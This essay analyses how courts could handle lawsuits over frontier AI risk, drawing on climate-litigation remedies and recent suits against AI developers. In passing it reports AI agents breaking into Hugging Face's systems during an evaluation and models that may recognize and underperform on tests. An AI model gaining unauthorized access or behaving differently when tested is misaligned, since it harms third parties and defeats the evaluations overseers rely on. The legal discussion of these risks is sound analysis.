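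These questions work well for AI. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Without knowing any biology, a judge reviewing an agency that relied on this judgement could ask whether the tests would have detected hidden capabilities, whether anyone outside the company had repeated the tests, and whether the people who made the judgement stood to gain from a release.

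The judge would also have to ask these questions about the plaintiff's estimates, and a chief executive's guess at the chance of disaster would hold up poorly against most of them. Johnson's method is better for deciding whether to make an agency reconsider than for deciding whether to halt a technology.

### From agencies' experiments to companies' models

Johnson limits his proposal to agency actions that are "non-regulatory in nature". An agency that fails to regulate OpenAI has less reason to underestimate the danger than a laboratory that wants to switch on its own machine, because the agency does not make the discovery or earn the profit. Consistent with this, Johnson found agencies much stricter with private companies than with themselves.

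The federal government has a stake in AI, though, because of the technology's military uses and the competition with China. Officials also negotiated the September accord, so admitting that voluntary controls had failed would embarrass them. These interests are weaker than a physicist's interest in an experiment, but they could lead officials to accept reassuring evidence too quickly.

The argument applies most directly to developers. A company that tests its own model, sets the risk threshold and decides whether to release the model is judging its own experiment, and both its investors and its ambitious scientists can bias that judgement. If an agency relies on the company's tests, this bias can affect the agency's conclusion, and a court that defers to the agency may unknowingly be deferring to the developer. Judges therefore have good reason to ask what the agency did to check the tests,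 even if they accept its scientific judgement once it has checked them.

The remedy applies less well to government inaction. A judge can stop one government experiment with a short order, but replacing missing regulation requires somebody to write a rule, which raises all the connected choices that worried Fuller. Johnson's argument would apply in full if the government ran dangerous AI experiments of its own, for instance by testing offensive agents on live networks.

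### The evidence in an AI case

Some of the most important evidence about frontier models is secret. The government's test for covered frontier models is classified, and developers treat much of their own testing as a trade secret. Judges routinely let the parties' lawyers see trade secrets if the lawyers agree not to disclose them. A judge can read classified documents in private, but the plaintiff cannot challenge documents they haven't seen, which prevents the exchange of arguments that Fuller considered essential.

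Judges sometimes avoid assessing secret evidence by relying only on the public record. The Supreme Court did this in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), when it upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell it or face an American ban. It could do so because the public evidence was enough. In an AI case, the public evidence may be only a press release, with the real results in a classified appendix. The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege, which removes the evidence from the case.

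Experts also disagree about what the tests measure. In *Ethyl*, they argued about the effects of lead but could agree on how much of it was in a blood sample. AI has no equivalent measure. A model may fail a test because it lacks an ability, because the testers gave it poor tools, or because it recognized the test, a possibility Anthropic itself has raised. A judge cannot resolve this disagreement but can ask why an agency trusted one test over another.

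The most serious problem may be that AI developers control some of the data. In *Ethyl*, the EPA could compare the companies' studies with academic ones. It gave little weight to a study by one company's scientist, who had tested eight children and found no sign that they swallowed lead dust. Universities could collect blood samples without Ethyl's permission. Outside researchers can test a released AI model, but only the developer has its training records and any unreleased models. If the agency never asked for this evidence, it will not be in the file that the judge reviews.

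### How fast courts and models move

AI may also change before a judge can rule. For example, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates the longest task that a model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In its January 2026 figures, that length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and about every 89 days since 2024. The table shows how many doublings would fit into the duration of some of the cases.

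| Proceeding | Days | Doublings at 196 days each | Doublings at 89 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Massachusetts v. EPA*, from petition (October 1999) to Supreme Court ruling (April 2007) | 2,721 | 13.9 | 30.6 |
| *Urgenda*, from summons (November 2013) to Supreme Court ruling (December 2019) | 2,221 | 11.3 | 25.0 |
| *Urgenda*, from summons to first judgment (June 2015) | 581 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*, from suit (September 1983) to injunction (May 1984) | about 250 | 1.3 | 2.8 |

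These numbers are not a forecast, since thirty doublings would turn a one-hour task into one that takes a person hundreds of thousands of working years, a meaningless figure. METR corrected its method in March 2026, reducing the values for recent models by up to 20%, and it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Task length is also a poor measure of danger. But even at the slower rate, task length would double three times in the time the first stage of *Urgenda* took, an eightfold increase, so the models that the experts described at the start would be obsolete by the time of the judgment.

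Delay in litigation matters most when a case depends on facts about particular models. *Massachusetts v. EPA* took more than seven years, but the main question, whether the EPA could refuse for reasons unrelated to danger, did not change. A plaintiff with an AI case should look for an equally lasting legal question, because an argument about whether a particular model such as Astra is safe would probably be pointless within a year.

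Courts can also move faster than agencies. The EPA announced in January 1971 that it might regulate lead in petrol and had not decided by October 1973, when a court gave it 30 days to do so. The agency issued the rule on the last day allowed. Judge George MacKinnon, who dissented in *Ethyl*, blamed the deadline for what he considered a flawed rule. His complaint matters because a hurried agency may produce a weak record that a developer can challenge.

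### Experts, special masters and audits

Federal judges can appoint their own experts under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, and both sides can question them. In 1996 a judge handling thousands of claims over silicone breast implants appointed four scientists to review the evidence. Two years later they reported finding no good evidence that the implants caused immune system diseases. The panel made the science much clearer, but a panel on frontier AI that took two years would report on outdated models.

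Finding neutral experts would be difficult. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work or have worked for developers, own shares in them or have campaigned against them. A judge could appoint experts with different interests and require them to disclose those interests. Hearing the experts together, as in the Philippines, might also help, because an expert who exaggerates can expect another to challenge them immediately.

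Court-appointed experts are less useful when a judge reviews an agency's decision on its existing file, because they can explain the tests in the file but usually cannot add new ones. Leventhal suggested giving appeals judges scientific aides to provide such explanations. Such an aide could tell a judge privately that an agency had misread a test, but the agency would need a chance to respond.

A judge can appoint a special master under Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure to do work the judge has no time for. A master with a security clearance could review thousands of pages of test records and report which ones mattered. Masters are probably most useful for handling disputes over documents or checking that a defendant is obeying an order. Neither a master nor a panel of experts can decide how much risk is acceptable.

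Some reformers wanted a separate environmental court, mainly because ordinary judges lack technical expertise. GAO, Congress's auditor, pointed out that judges mainly have to check whether the EPA followed a reasonable process, not decide technical disputes. On that view, a special court for AI would solve the wrong problem. It would also have very few cases. GAO also described commissions that would organize debates between experts with conflicting views and put the results on the public record. Such a commission could help a judge if it reported before the lawsuit began.

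Independent audits may be the most practical aid to judges, since auditors can examine models while they are in use and judges can read the results later. Caputo proposes "deference to audit", under which courts would stop deferring to an agency's expertise and instead check that the agency had audited its AI tools to a set standard. The proposal concerns the AI that agencies themselves use, such as systems that sort benefit claims. Judges could extend it to frontier models by giving an agency's safety conclusions more weight when a competent outsider had tested them.

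Much would depend on the auditors, because each developer hires its own under the September accord. If the Commerce Department denied a petition because the companies already had auditors, a judge could ask who chose the auditors, whether the auditors had access to unreleased models and training records, and whether anyone at the department had read any of their reports.

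## What a court can order a government to do, and what past orders achieved

A judge who finds that a government has unlawfully failed to act must then choose an order, which can range from only declaring the breach to writing the missing rules. Courts have tried most of the options in between, chiefly in climate cases, and some of those judgments are now old enough to show how governments respond. Elections, energy prices and a pandemic also affected the results, so a judgment did not necessarily cause the changes that followed it.

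### Declarations

A court can issue a declaration that the government has broken the law and leave the government to decide how to comply. Judges find declarations easy to justify because they don't have to make policy. The weakness is that the government can dispute what compliance requires.

In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the European Court of Human Rights declined to prescribe particular climate measures for Switzerland. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization that supports democracy, reports in *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)* that the Swiss government paid the €80,000 it owed in costs on time. But in August 2024, less than five months after the judgment, the government said its climate policy already complied. Before the judgment, Parliament had already passed the laws the government relied on, so they are not evidence that the judgment worked,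 even though the main ones took effect afterwards.

The Committee of Ministers, made up of representatives of the Council of Europe's member governments, supervises compliance. In September 2025 it invited Switzerland to consider an independent climate council. Switzerland refused on 30 September 2026. Boillet and Blattner (2026), in *Death by a Thousand Cuts*, describe the refusal as part of a pattern of resistance since the judgment. On 4 December the Committee warned that Switzerland might miss its 2030 emissions target and asked how the government planned to meet it, as Südostschweiz's *Europarat verlangt von der Schweiz mehr Einsatz beim Klimaschutz* reported. The Committee did welcome an outside review that the government had commissioned. Greenpeace Schweiz's *KlimaSeniorinnen-Urteil* (2026), a joint statement with the claimants, treats the Committee's December decision as a third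 finding that Switzerland has not complied.

The Committee will review the case again by December 2027, possibly more than three and a half years after the judgment, according to Blick's *«Aînées pour le climat»*. The Committee can ask the Court to rule that a state has failed to comply with a judgment, but it very rarely does. It did so over Turkey's detention of the activist Osman Kavala. Turkey lost again in 2022 and still kept him in prison for years.

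A declaration that the United Kingdom lacked an adequate framework for frontier AI would probably start a similar exchange of reports. It would give members of Parliament a strong argument for a bill but would not set a deadline for passing one.

### Orders to answer, and deadlines

A court can order officials to answer a question they have avoided, as the Supreme Court did in *Massachusetts v. EPA* in April 2007. The EPA published its endangerment finding, that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare, 32 months later, on 15 December 2009, under a new president. It then set emission standards for cars, starting with model year 2012. The finding became the legal basis for nearly all climate rules under the Clean Air Act, according to PBS News' *Groups sue Trump's EPA over repeal of rule that supported climate protections*.

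The finding would have been very unlikely without the ruling, which rejected the EPA's claim that it lacked authority. Barack Obama's election better explains the timing, since George W. Bush's administration did not issue a finding in its more than 20 months in office after the ruling.

After another election, the EPA repealed the finding and every federal greenhouse gas standard for vehicles on 12 February 2026. Guillén and Chemnick (2026) found in *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* that the final rule relied on legal arguments and did not challenge the science. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Regulatory Reset*, the EPA based the repeal on a new interpretation of section 202 of the Clean Air Act, the section at issue in *Massachusetts*.

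On 18 February, health and environmental groups sued over the EPA's repeal of its climate finding, and 24 states and a dozen counties and cities followed on 19 March, according to a timeline by the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. In April, states and campaign groups also asked the EPA to reconsider the repeal because it had used technical analyses completed after the public comment period. *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding* (Lotshaw, 2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit refused on 5 October to suspend the repeal during a challenge by young people. The law firm Davis Polk expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court.

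The 2007 order still left opponents of the repeal in a better position than the original petitioners, who had to challenge a refusal to begin the process. Opponents can now challenge a published decision with reasons and a record. An answer to an AI petition would help later challengers in the same way, even if a later administration reversed it.

A judge can check whether a deadline was met without any technical knowledge, and a deadline is easiest to justify when Congress has already set one. In November 2025 Congress gave the Justice Department 30 days to publish its records on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The department did not review the foreign-language documents, and the journalist Katie Phang sued. IBTimes UK's *Federal Appeals Court Rejects Trump DOJ's Bid to Halt Epstein Files Review* (2026) reports that Judge Emmet Sullivan ordered the review to begin by 2 July 2026. The department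 missed that deadline. In September Sullivan said it was premature to hold the attorney general in contempt, but he rejected "administrative inconvenience" as an excuse and set a new deadline. On 28 October, almost four months after the first deadline, the D.C. Circuit refused the department's request to postpone the start of the review.

Phang had a recent statute, a fixed date and a task that required no judgement about risk. A group suing over an unanswered AI petition would have a vaguer duty to enforce, so it should expect at least as much delay.

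### Orders to reach a stated result

A court can also set the required result and let the government choose how to achieve it, as the Dutch courts did in *Urgenda*. In June 2015, when a court in The Hague first ordered a 25% cut in greenhouse gas emissions by 2020, the government expected its existing policies to achieve at most 17%.

According to official figures, Dutch emissions in 2020 were a little over 25% below 1990 levels, so the state met the target. In 2019 the reduction had been only about 18%. The pandemic cut traffic and industrial output in 2020, the winter was mild, and cheap gas and a higher European carbon price made coal power less profitable. Emissions rose by about 2% in 2021, and the reduction fell slightly below 25% again. Without the pandemic and the mild winter, the Netherlands would probably have missed the target.

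The order still changed policy. To help comply, the government closed a coal-fired power station in Amsterdam at the end of 2019, years earlier than planned. In April 2020 it announced further limits on coal plants and other measures, many of which Urgenda had suggested. But by 2018, before most of these steps, the official forecast of the emissions cut for 2020 had already risen to 23%, with a range of 19% to 27%. Comparing 17% with 25% therefore exaggerates what the judges achieved.

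Such an order is hard to enforce before its deadline. Nobody could prove a breach until 2020 was over, and by then no court could have reduced that year's emissions. The order also carried no fine. A Dutch court did attach a penalty in a 2025 case about nitrogen pollution, but the €10 million the state would owe for missing a 2030 target is small compared with the cost of complying.

AI risk has no agreed unit, so a judge could not set an equivalent target for it. The judge could instead require reports on all serious incidents, but that would measure disclosure rather than risk.

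### Giving legislators time to repair a law

Striking down a weak safety law immediately would leave people with less protection. Some constitutional courts therefore declare such a law unconstitutional but keep it in force until a deadline, which lawyers call suspended invalidity.

In *Neubauer*, Germany's Constitutional Court gave legislators until the end of 2022 to set emissions targets for the years after 2030. It published the decision on 29 April 2021, and the cabinet approved a bill on 12 May. The amended law took effect on 31 August, 16 months before the deadline. It set annual targets for 2031 to 2040 and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. It also raised the 2030 target from 55% to 65%, which the judges had not required.

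The speed of the change suggests that the judgment mattered, but the politics also favoured a higher target. The European Union had just agreed to raise its own, and the Greens were doing well in the polls before Germany's September election. Three years later, with emissions from transport and buildings above their limits, legislators removed the law's binding annual targets for individual sectors but kept the long-term targets.

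South Korea's legislature took much longer under a similar order. The Constitutional Court of Korea (2024) left the country's climate law in force but gave the National Assembly until 28 February 2026 to amend it. The Assembly missed the deadline, partly because of political instability and elections, according to International IDEA's *Do-Hyun Kim et al v South Korea (Constitutional Court, 2024)*. *‘탄소중립기본법’, 국회 본회의로···환경단체 “위헌” “무책임” 반발*, a report in the Seoul newspaper 경향신문, says legislators did not set up a public consultation until early February. The consultation's panel of 300 citizens wanted larger emissions cuts in the early years.

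The Assembly passed the amendment on 26 August, 179 days late. It requires emissions cuts of 53% to 61% by 2035, 69% to 80% by 2040 and 84% to 90% by 2045, all measured from 2018 levels. The lower figures are based on equal cuts each year, and only the upper ones follow the faster path that the citizens chose. According to another newspaper report, 세계일보's *‘2040년 NDC 69~80%’ 탄소중립기본법, 국회 본회의 통과*, emissions trading and other regulation must follow the lower figures, and the president will choose the exact 2040 target by June 2031.

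International IDEA considers the order implemented, though late. The campaign group Plan 1.5 argues that the new law still pushes too much of the burden onto future generations. They can both be right, because legislators filled the gap that the judges identified, but it would take another case to settle whether they filled it adequately. The missed deadline also shows the weakness of this kind of order, since letting the old law lapse would have harmed the people who had won the case.

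A court can order suspended invalidity only when there is an existing law to declare invalid. This remedy could suit a challenge to South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, if that law proved too weak. A court could not use it to make the United States Congress pass its first binding statute on frontier models.

### Supervision, and rules written by judges

Under continuing supervision, the court keeps the case open and makes officials report back. The best-known climate example began when Asghar Leghari, a Pakistani farmer, complained that his government was not carrying out its climate policy. In September 2015 the Lahore High Court agreed. It told ministries to name an official responsible for climate and list what they would do by the end of the year. Ten days later it created a commission of 21 officials and experts, led by the lawyer Parvez Hassan, to oversee the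 work.

In *Leghari v. Federation of Pakistan*, the court's commission reported that officials had completed about 66% of the priority tasks by January 2017. The court dissolved the commission in 2018 and replaced it with a smaller standing committee, which could return to court if the government fell behind. *Global Trends in Climate Litigation* (2026) lists *Leghari* among the decisions cited most often in lawsuits in the Global South.

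The 66% figure is weak evidence of progress, because the commission was reporting on its own programme and many of the tasks were plans and studies, which a ministry can complete without making anybody safer. Pakistan's parliament passed a Climate Change Act in 2017, but in 2024 the Supreme Court was still pressing the government to set up the authority the act had created. *Leghari* got idle ministries working, but it depended heavily on an unusually committed judge, Syed Mansoor Ali Shah, and on a policy the government had already adopted.

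Colombia's Supreme Court had less success with an April 2018 order that gave the government four months to produce a plan against deforestation in the Amazon. A year later, the young people who had won the case went back to court and said officials had not complied.

Judges have occasionally written the rules themselves. In *Vishaka v. State of Rajasthan* (1997), India's Supreme Court found that the country had no law against sexual harassment at work. It issued guidelines that employers had to follow until Parliament passed one, including a requirement to set up complaints committees headed by women. Parliament took 16 years to replace the guidelines, and in 2012 the court found that many states had still not put them into practice. The judges protected some women much sooner than Parliament would have, but they had no inspectors to enforce the guidelines. They drew on an international convention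 about discrimination when writing them. A judge writing rules for frontier models would have no comparable text and would have to revise the rules each time the models changed.

### How often governments obey

These cases are famous, so they are a poor sample. *Global Trends in Climate Litigation* counts more than 3,600 climate cases in 62 countries, and most never produced an order like those above. International IDEA has started a *Climate Rulings Implementation Tracker* to follow what governments do after major rulings, but it leaves out the many plaintiffs who lost.

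*The Endgame of Administrative Law* (2018), by the American legal scholar Nicholas Parrillo, provides broader evidence from outside climate law. Parrillo examined thousands of opinions and court filings about federal agencies that had disobeyed orders. He found that agencies ordered to act often ask for more time and that judges usually grant it. Judges sometimes hold agencies in contempt, but higher courts have blocked almost every fine or prison sentence. Parrillo thinks a contempt finding still has considerable force because officials find it shameful. That force may vary with the administration.

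Agencies often miss deadlines set by Congress, too. A 1985 study by the Environmental and Energy Study Institute and the Environmental Law Institute found that the EPA had met only 14% of them. The European Implementation Network, a group of nonprofits, has found that European governments have yet to carry out nearly half of the leading human rights judgments from the previous ten years.

Partial compliance may still be useful, and a late rule is better than none if the danger remains. But International IDEA warns that relying too much on judges can provoke a political backlash, and that ignored rulings can leave people disillusioned with democracy.

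### Three orders for frontier AI

The outlines below assume that an American plaintiff has standing and that the court has found a breach of duty. The Commerce Department stands in for whichever agency has the relevant power.

| Order in outline | What the court would check | How officials could comply without reducing the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Within 90 days, grant or deny the petition in writing, and explain how the department assessed the Astra finding and the Hugging Face reports | The date, and whether the reply deals with the petition and the evidence attached to it | Deny the petition with adequate reasons |
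| Within 12 months, publish the level of catastrophic risk at which developers must take further precautions, with the evidence for it and a date for review | Whether the threshold exists, whether a developer could tell when it had crossed it, and whether the reasons are rational | Set the threshold too high to affect any model |
| Allow no developer to release a covered model until an independent tester has examined it for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks | Whether each release had a test report, and whether the tester was independent and had full access | Approve weak tests |

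A court could enforce the first order under existing law if the department had a duty to answer and had already delayed unreasonably. A judge would not normally order an answer within 90 days of the petition. The order should name one agency, because officials can otherwise refer the question to another agency. *Global Trends in Climate Litigation* describes a Malaysian case over advertising by fossil fuel companies in which two ministries each claim that the other is responsible.

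A court could issue the second order only if a statute required a risk threshold, and no federal statute does. The idea is plausible because nuclear regulators have set such thresholds. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a goal that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death, or roughly five in 10 million a year. The commission had started work after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, so a 12-month deadline would be ambitious.

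That goal would not work well for AI. If the 5% median estimate of extinction risk in the AI Impacts survey were spread evenly over a century, the risk would be about five in 10,000 a year, or 1,000 times the nuclear goal. But the 5% is a summary of opinions, so the department would probably choose a capability threshold instead, such as whether a model can break into a well-defended network without human help. A judge could check whether the department had explained its choice but could not decide whether the threshold was strict enough.

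The third order would reduce the risk most directly if it worked, but a court could not enforce it today. No federal agency has the power to block a release, and a judge cannot create that power or pay for the testers. Under a licensing statute, a court could order officials to stop approving models without the required test. It could easily count the test reports but would struggle to judge the tests themselves. An order that applied only at release would also miss some dangers that arise earlier, such as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation.

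### Emergency orders

A plaintiff who fears a catastrophe within months will want an order before trial. To get one in federal court, the plaintiff must show that they are likely to win, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, and that fairness and the public interest favour it. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's use of sonar, which environmentalists believed would injure whales. It held that a possibility of irreparable harm was not enough and gave great weight to the Navy's need to train.

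Both points count against a plaintiff suing over AI risk. Extinction is irreparable, but hardly anyone claims that it is likely before a trial could finish. Officials would also cite defence and competition with China. As with standing, a narrower claim about break-ins by AI agents would be easier to support.

Emergency orders usually preserve the existing situation, which suits people trying to stop a government project. In October 2026 a judge in Texas halted border wall construction in the Big Bend area, and the Department of Justice filed an *Application for a Stay of the Injunction* asking the Supreme Court to lift the order. Requests to halt a project also often fail. *DC Circ. Panel Won't Halt Border Wall On Tribal Land* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a divided D.C. Circuit panel refused the following month to stop construction on land claimed by the Tohono O'odham Nation. When the complaint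 is that the government has done nothing, preserving the existing situation leaves developers unregulated. The plaintiff therefore has to ask for a change, which judges are more reluctant to order early in a case.

The Epstein case suggests a more modest request. The D.C. Circuit let Sullivan's order stand partly because "merely initiating review" of documents would not irreparably harm the government. A plaintiff in an AI case could ask the judge to order the agency to start reviewing a petition, preserve its test records and follow a fast timetable. These steps would not stop a dangerous release, but they would prevent the agency from waiting another year before starting its review.

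### If developers move abroad

Governments may object that court-ordered regulation, such as a testing requirement, would drive developers to countries with weaker rules. This objection does not apply to an order to answer a petition, which imposes nothing on companies.

Whether a developer can avoid a rule by moving depends largely on whether the rule applies where models are trained or where they are sold. The EU's AI Act covers developers that put models on the European market, wherever they are based. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the planned law, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. Companies have found it easier to withhold products. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release an advanced model in the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty. Withholding a model gives Europeans little protection against a catastrophe,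 because someone elsewhere could still use it to attack a European hospital.

The United States has more leverage over AI developers than any other country. Its developers depend on American staff, investors and customers, and on data centres that would take years and a great deal of electricity to replace. Export controls on advanced chips also limit where developers could move. A rule that covered both training and sales in the United States would be hard to escape, though a developer that did leave would take its most dangerous research beyond the reach of American inspectors.

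The Dutch government made a related argument in *Urgenda*, that companies would move their emissions to other countries. The appeal court rejected it because the state had not supported it with evidence. A judge could treat threats to relocate the same way. Under either of the first two model orders, the agency would have to investigate how many developers were likely to leave and explain how that affected its decision.

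## Suits against developers where governments have not acted

A successful suit against a government may produce only a late rule or a carefully argued refusal, so some plaintiffs have sued the developers instead. Under private law, a plaintiff must show that the company has committed a legal wrong or is about to, but does not have to prove that an agency had a duty to regulate it. If the plaintiff succeeds, the judge can order the company itself to stop.

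Suing developers instead of the government has drawbacks, though. The constitutional and human-rights duties to protect life bind states, so a plaintiff cannot use them against a company. Private law also mostly compensates people for harm that has already happened, and no AI catastrophe has occurred. The lack of federal rules helps the plaintiff because a developer cannot cite a federal licence as a defence, but it also means a judge would have to set the first binding limit.

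### Hunt v. OpenAI

In June 2023, before the current lawsuits, anonymous internet users brought a proposed class action against OpenAI and its investor Microsoft, mainly over the use of their personal data. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*, they also sought a temporary freeze on the development and sale of OpenAI's products until the company had taken several steps, such as setting up an independent council to approve new uses. They dropped the case within months.

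In May 2025 Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii, sued OpenAI in federal court solely over AI safety. He had worked with state legislators for two years on bills to create an Office of AI Safety, but the bills died early, as he recounted in Today Headline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. Representing himself, he sought an order barring the company's products and services from Hawaii until it could show that it had comprehensive safety measures. His five claims, all under state law, were public nuisance, breach of the public trust, negligent design and two kinds of product liability.

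OpenAI argued that AI regulation was a political question for Congress and the President. Hunt answered in his article that he was not comfortable leaving it to a president and a Congress that had done nothing. On 17 September 2025, Judge Jill Otake dismissed the case because Hunt lacked standing. She did not rule on OpenAI's political question argument because a new complaint might make it irrelevant.

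Judge Otake of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii considered Hunt's alleged harms too speculative, emphasizing his wording that AI "could" disrupt professional jobs and "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture. Hunt also relied on his expertise in AI safety, but Otake found that knowing a subject does not give someone a personal stake in a lawsuit. She quoted a California judge who had dismissed a similar complaint in 2024 and reminded the plaintiffs that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

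Otake also doubted that the ban would help, since other companies could keep offering comparable systems in Hawaii. Hunt cited *Massachusetts v. EPA*, where a partial remedy had been enough. Otake replied that Congress had given Massachusetts a procedural right to challenge the EPA, which relaxed the usual requirements, and that Hunt had no such right. A plaintiff who sues a developer therefore lacks an advantage that someone whose petition was denied may have. The ban also would not have stopped OpenAI from training models in California, and a catastrophe that began there could still have reached Hawaii.

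Otake permanently rejected the public trust claim because Hawaii's constitution requires "the State and its political subdivisions" to protect natural resources, and OpenAI is neither. Hunt pointed out that government bodies in Hawaii use OpenAI's systems, but he had not sued any of them. Otake gave him until 8 October 2025 to rewrite the other four claims, and there is no sign of a later ruling in his favour.

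### The nonprofits' suit

Four nonprofits filed a much more ambitious suit in the Superior Court in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, a consumer group; Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online; the Alliance for Secure AI; and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, SpaceX's AI division. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the complaint for them.

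The complaint alleges that the companies know "there is no reliable method to control their AI systems", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. The complaint also alleges that the danger will grow as companies use their models to build the next ones. Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Defendants in California normally have 30 days after receiving a complaint to answer it in court, and there was no sign of an answer by early December.

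The nonprofits avoided the federal rules on standing that defeated Hunt by suing in state court. The companies might prefer federal court, but they will have trouble moving the case there. Defendants cannot move a case to federal court just because the parties come from different states if one of the defendants is from the state where the plaintiff sued, and four of these five companies have their headquarters in California. If the companies found another ground for moving the case, a federal judge who thought the nonprofits lacked standing would have to send it back to state court, not dismiss it.

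### California's unfair competition law

The nonprofits rely on section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, which prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". The law protects the public as well as competitors. Judges can grant injunctions against anyone who "proposes to engage" in such a practice, so a plaintiff does not have to wait until the company has done it. Private plaintiffs can seek an injunction and the return of money they have lost, but not damages.

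California courts define "unfair" in different ways. Some ask whether the practice violates a public policy found in a particular law, and others weigh its harm against its benefits. The complaint seems to be written for the first test. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the complaint names three public policies: developing frontier AI safely, preventing businesses from creating a public nuisance, and protecting computer systems from unauthorized access.

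The policy on computer systems has the best evidence behind it, because OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face. OpenAI could answer that California's computer crime law punishes people who knowingly gain access without permission, and that no employee knew. But under a California law in force since January 2026, a developer cannot defend itself by claiming that its AI caused the harm autonomously, although it can still dispute causation and whether the harm was foreseeable.

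The policy of safe development is less certain, because SB 53 does not require developers to stop building better models. Developers can argue that legislators chose disclosure over prohibition after Governor Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047. In *Cel-Tech* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that plaintiffs cannot use the unfair competition law against conduct that the legislature has clearly permitted. SB 53 does not expressly permit a developer that publishes a safety framework to release whatever it likes, so *Cel-Tech* probably would not get the case dismissed at the start. The history of the two bills would still make a judge hesitate to order a freeze.

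Under the second test, the companies would list the benefits of AI. Mark Zuckerberg did so in August 2026, when he wrote that AI would bring more people prosperity, health and freedom. The judge would then have to weigh better medicines against a small and disputed chance of disaster, which is the kind of choice judges usually say they should not make.

### Standing through diverted resources

Since voters tightened the law in 2004, a private plaintiff suing under section 17200 must have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. According to Boston 25 News, the nonprofits claim they met this requirement by diverting resources from other planned work to deal with the harms that each company's models could cause.

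The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023). Aetna, a health insurer, had a policy of discouraging its network doctors from referring patients outside the network. The Association, which represents doctors, spent an estimated 200 to 250 hours of staff time investigating the policy and advising its members. The court unanimously held that this staff time could count as lost money. An organization can sue if it had a genuine mission before the dispute, the practice threatened that mission, and it spent resources responding to the practice, not counting those spent preparing the lawsuit.

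A year later, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this kind of spending as a basis for standing in federal court, so the same four groups would probably fail there. They have a good chance in California, but they will need detailed records. Hours that Heat Initiative's staff spent helping families after a chatbot harmed a child would count more clearly than hours spent writing about extinction. The groups may also need to link some of their costs to each company, and work done in response to OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face does little to show costs caused by Meta. A group founded mainly to oppose AI development would have to show that fighting these companies went beyond its normal work.

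### Public nuisance

Platkin argues that the companies create a public nuisance by building and releasing models they know could cause a catastrophe, according to Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, a reprint of the plaintiffs' announcement. In California, a public nuisance is something that harms health or interferes with the use of property for a considerable number of people at once, and the interference must be substantial and unreasonable.

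A private person can normally sue over a public nuisance only after suffering a special injury, different from everyone else's. The nonprofits would struggle to show one, and extinction would injure everyone alike. This may be why they present the nuisance as an unfair business practice, a claim that requires only that they lost some money. The companies will probably object that the nonprofits are evading the special injury rule.

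California's leading modern case helps the plaintiffs. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier. The companies were liable because they had actively promoted a use they knew to be hazardous, not merely because they had made or sold a dangerous product. AI developers' published warnings could help prove such knowledge.

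But the paint was already on the walls and had poisoned children, and the judge ordered the companies to pay for removing it. Most of the nuisance in the AI suit has not happened yet. The break-ins that have happened affected particular companies and websites, so a judge may not see a "considerable number" of victims. Courts elsewhere have also resisted using nuisance law against products. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers because it thought nuisance law did not cover the sale of lawful products.

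### A ban on more capable models

The nonprofits want an immediate order that would stop each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model. Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks* reports that the order would also end work on systems designed to keep improving themselves without human oversight.

A judge would first have to decide what "more capable" means. A new model may be better than the old one at writing software but worse at biology. Companies also improve existing models by giving them better tools or more time to work on a problem, and it is unclear whether that would violate the order. An injunction has to be clear enough for a defendant to know what would put it in contempt, so this one would have to specify the tests, the thresholds and who would run the tests.

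The ban would also treat the five companies unequally. Each could keep using its own best model, so the company ahead on the day of the order would stay ahead of the other four. A rival outside the lawsuit, in China or elsewhere, could overtake all of them.

The remedy also does not match the evidence. The incidents in the complaint involved existing models, which the ban would leave in use. The plaintiffs can reply that companies that cannot control today's systems should not build stronger ones. That is a sensible policy argument, but a judge who thinks the proven wrong is letting agents break into other people's computers would look for an order aimed at the break-ins.

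### Florida and the eight states

State attorneys general are better placed to sue than a nonprofit. They can bring public nuisance cases without showing a special injury, and consumer protection laws let them seek penalties as well as injunctions. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026 in Highlands County. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten claims, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state seeks up to $10,000 for each violation.

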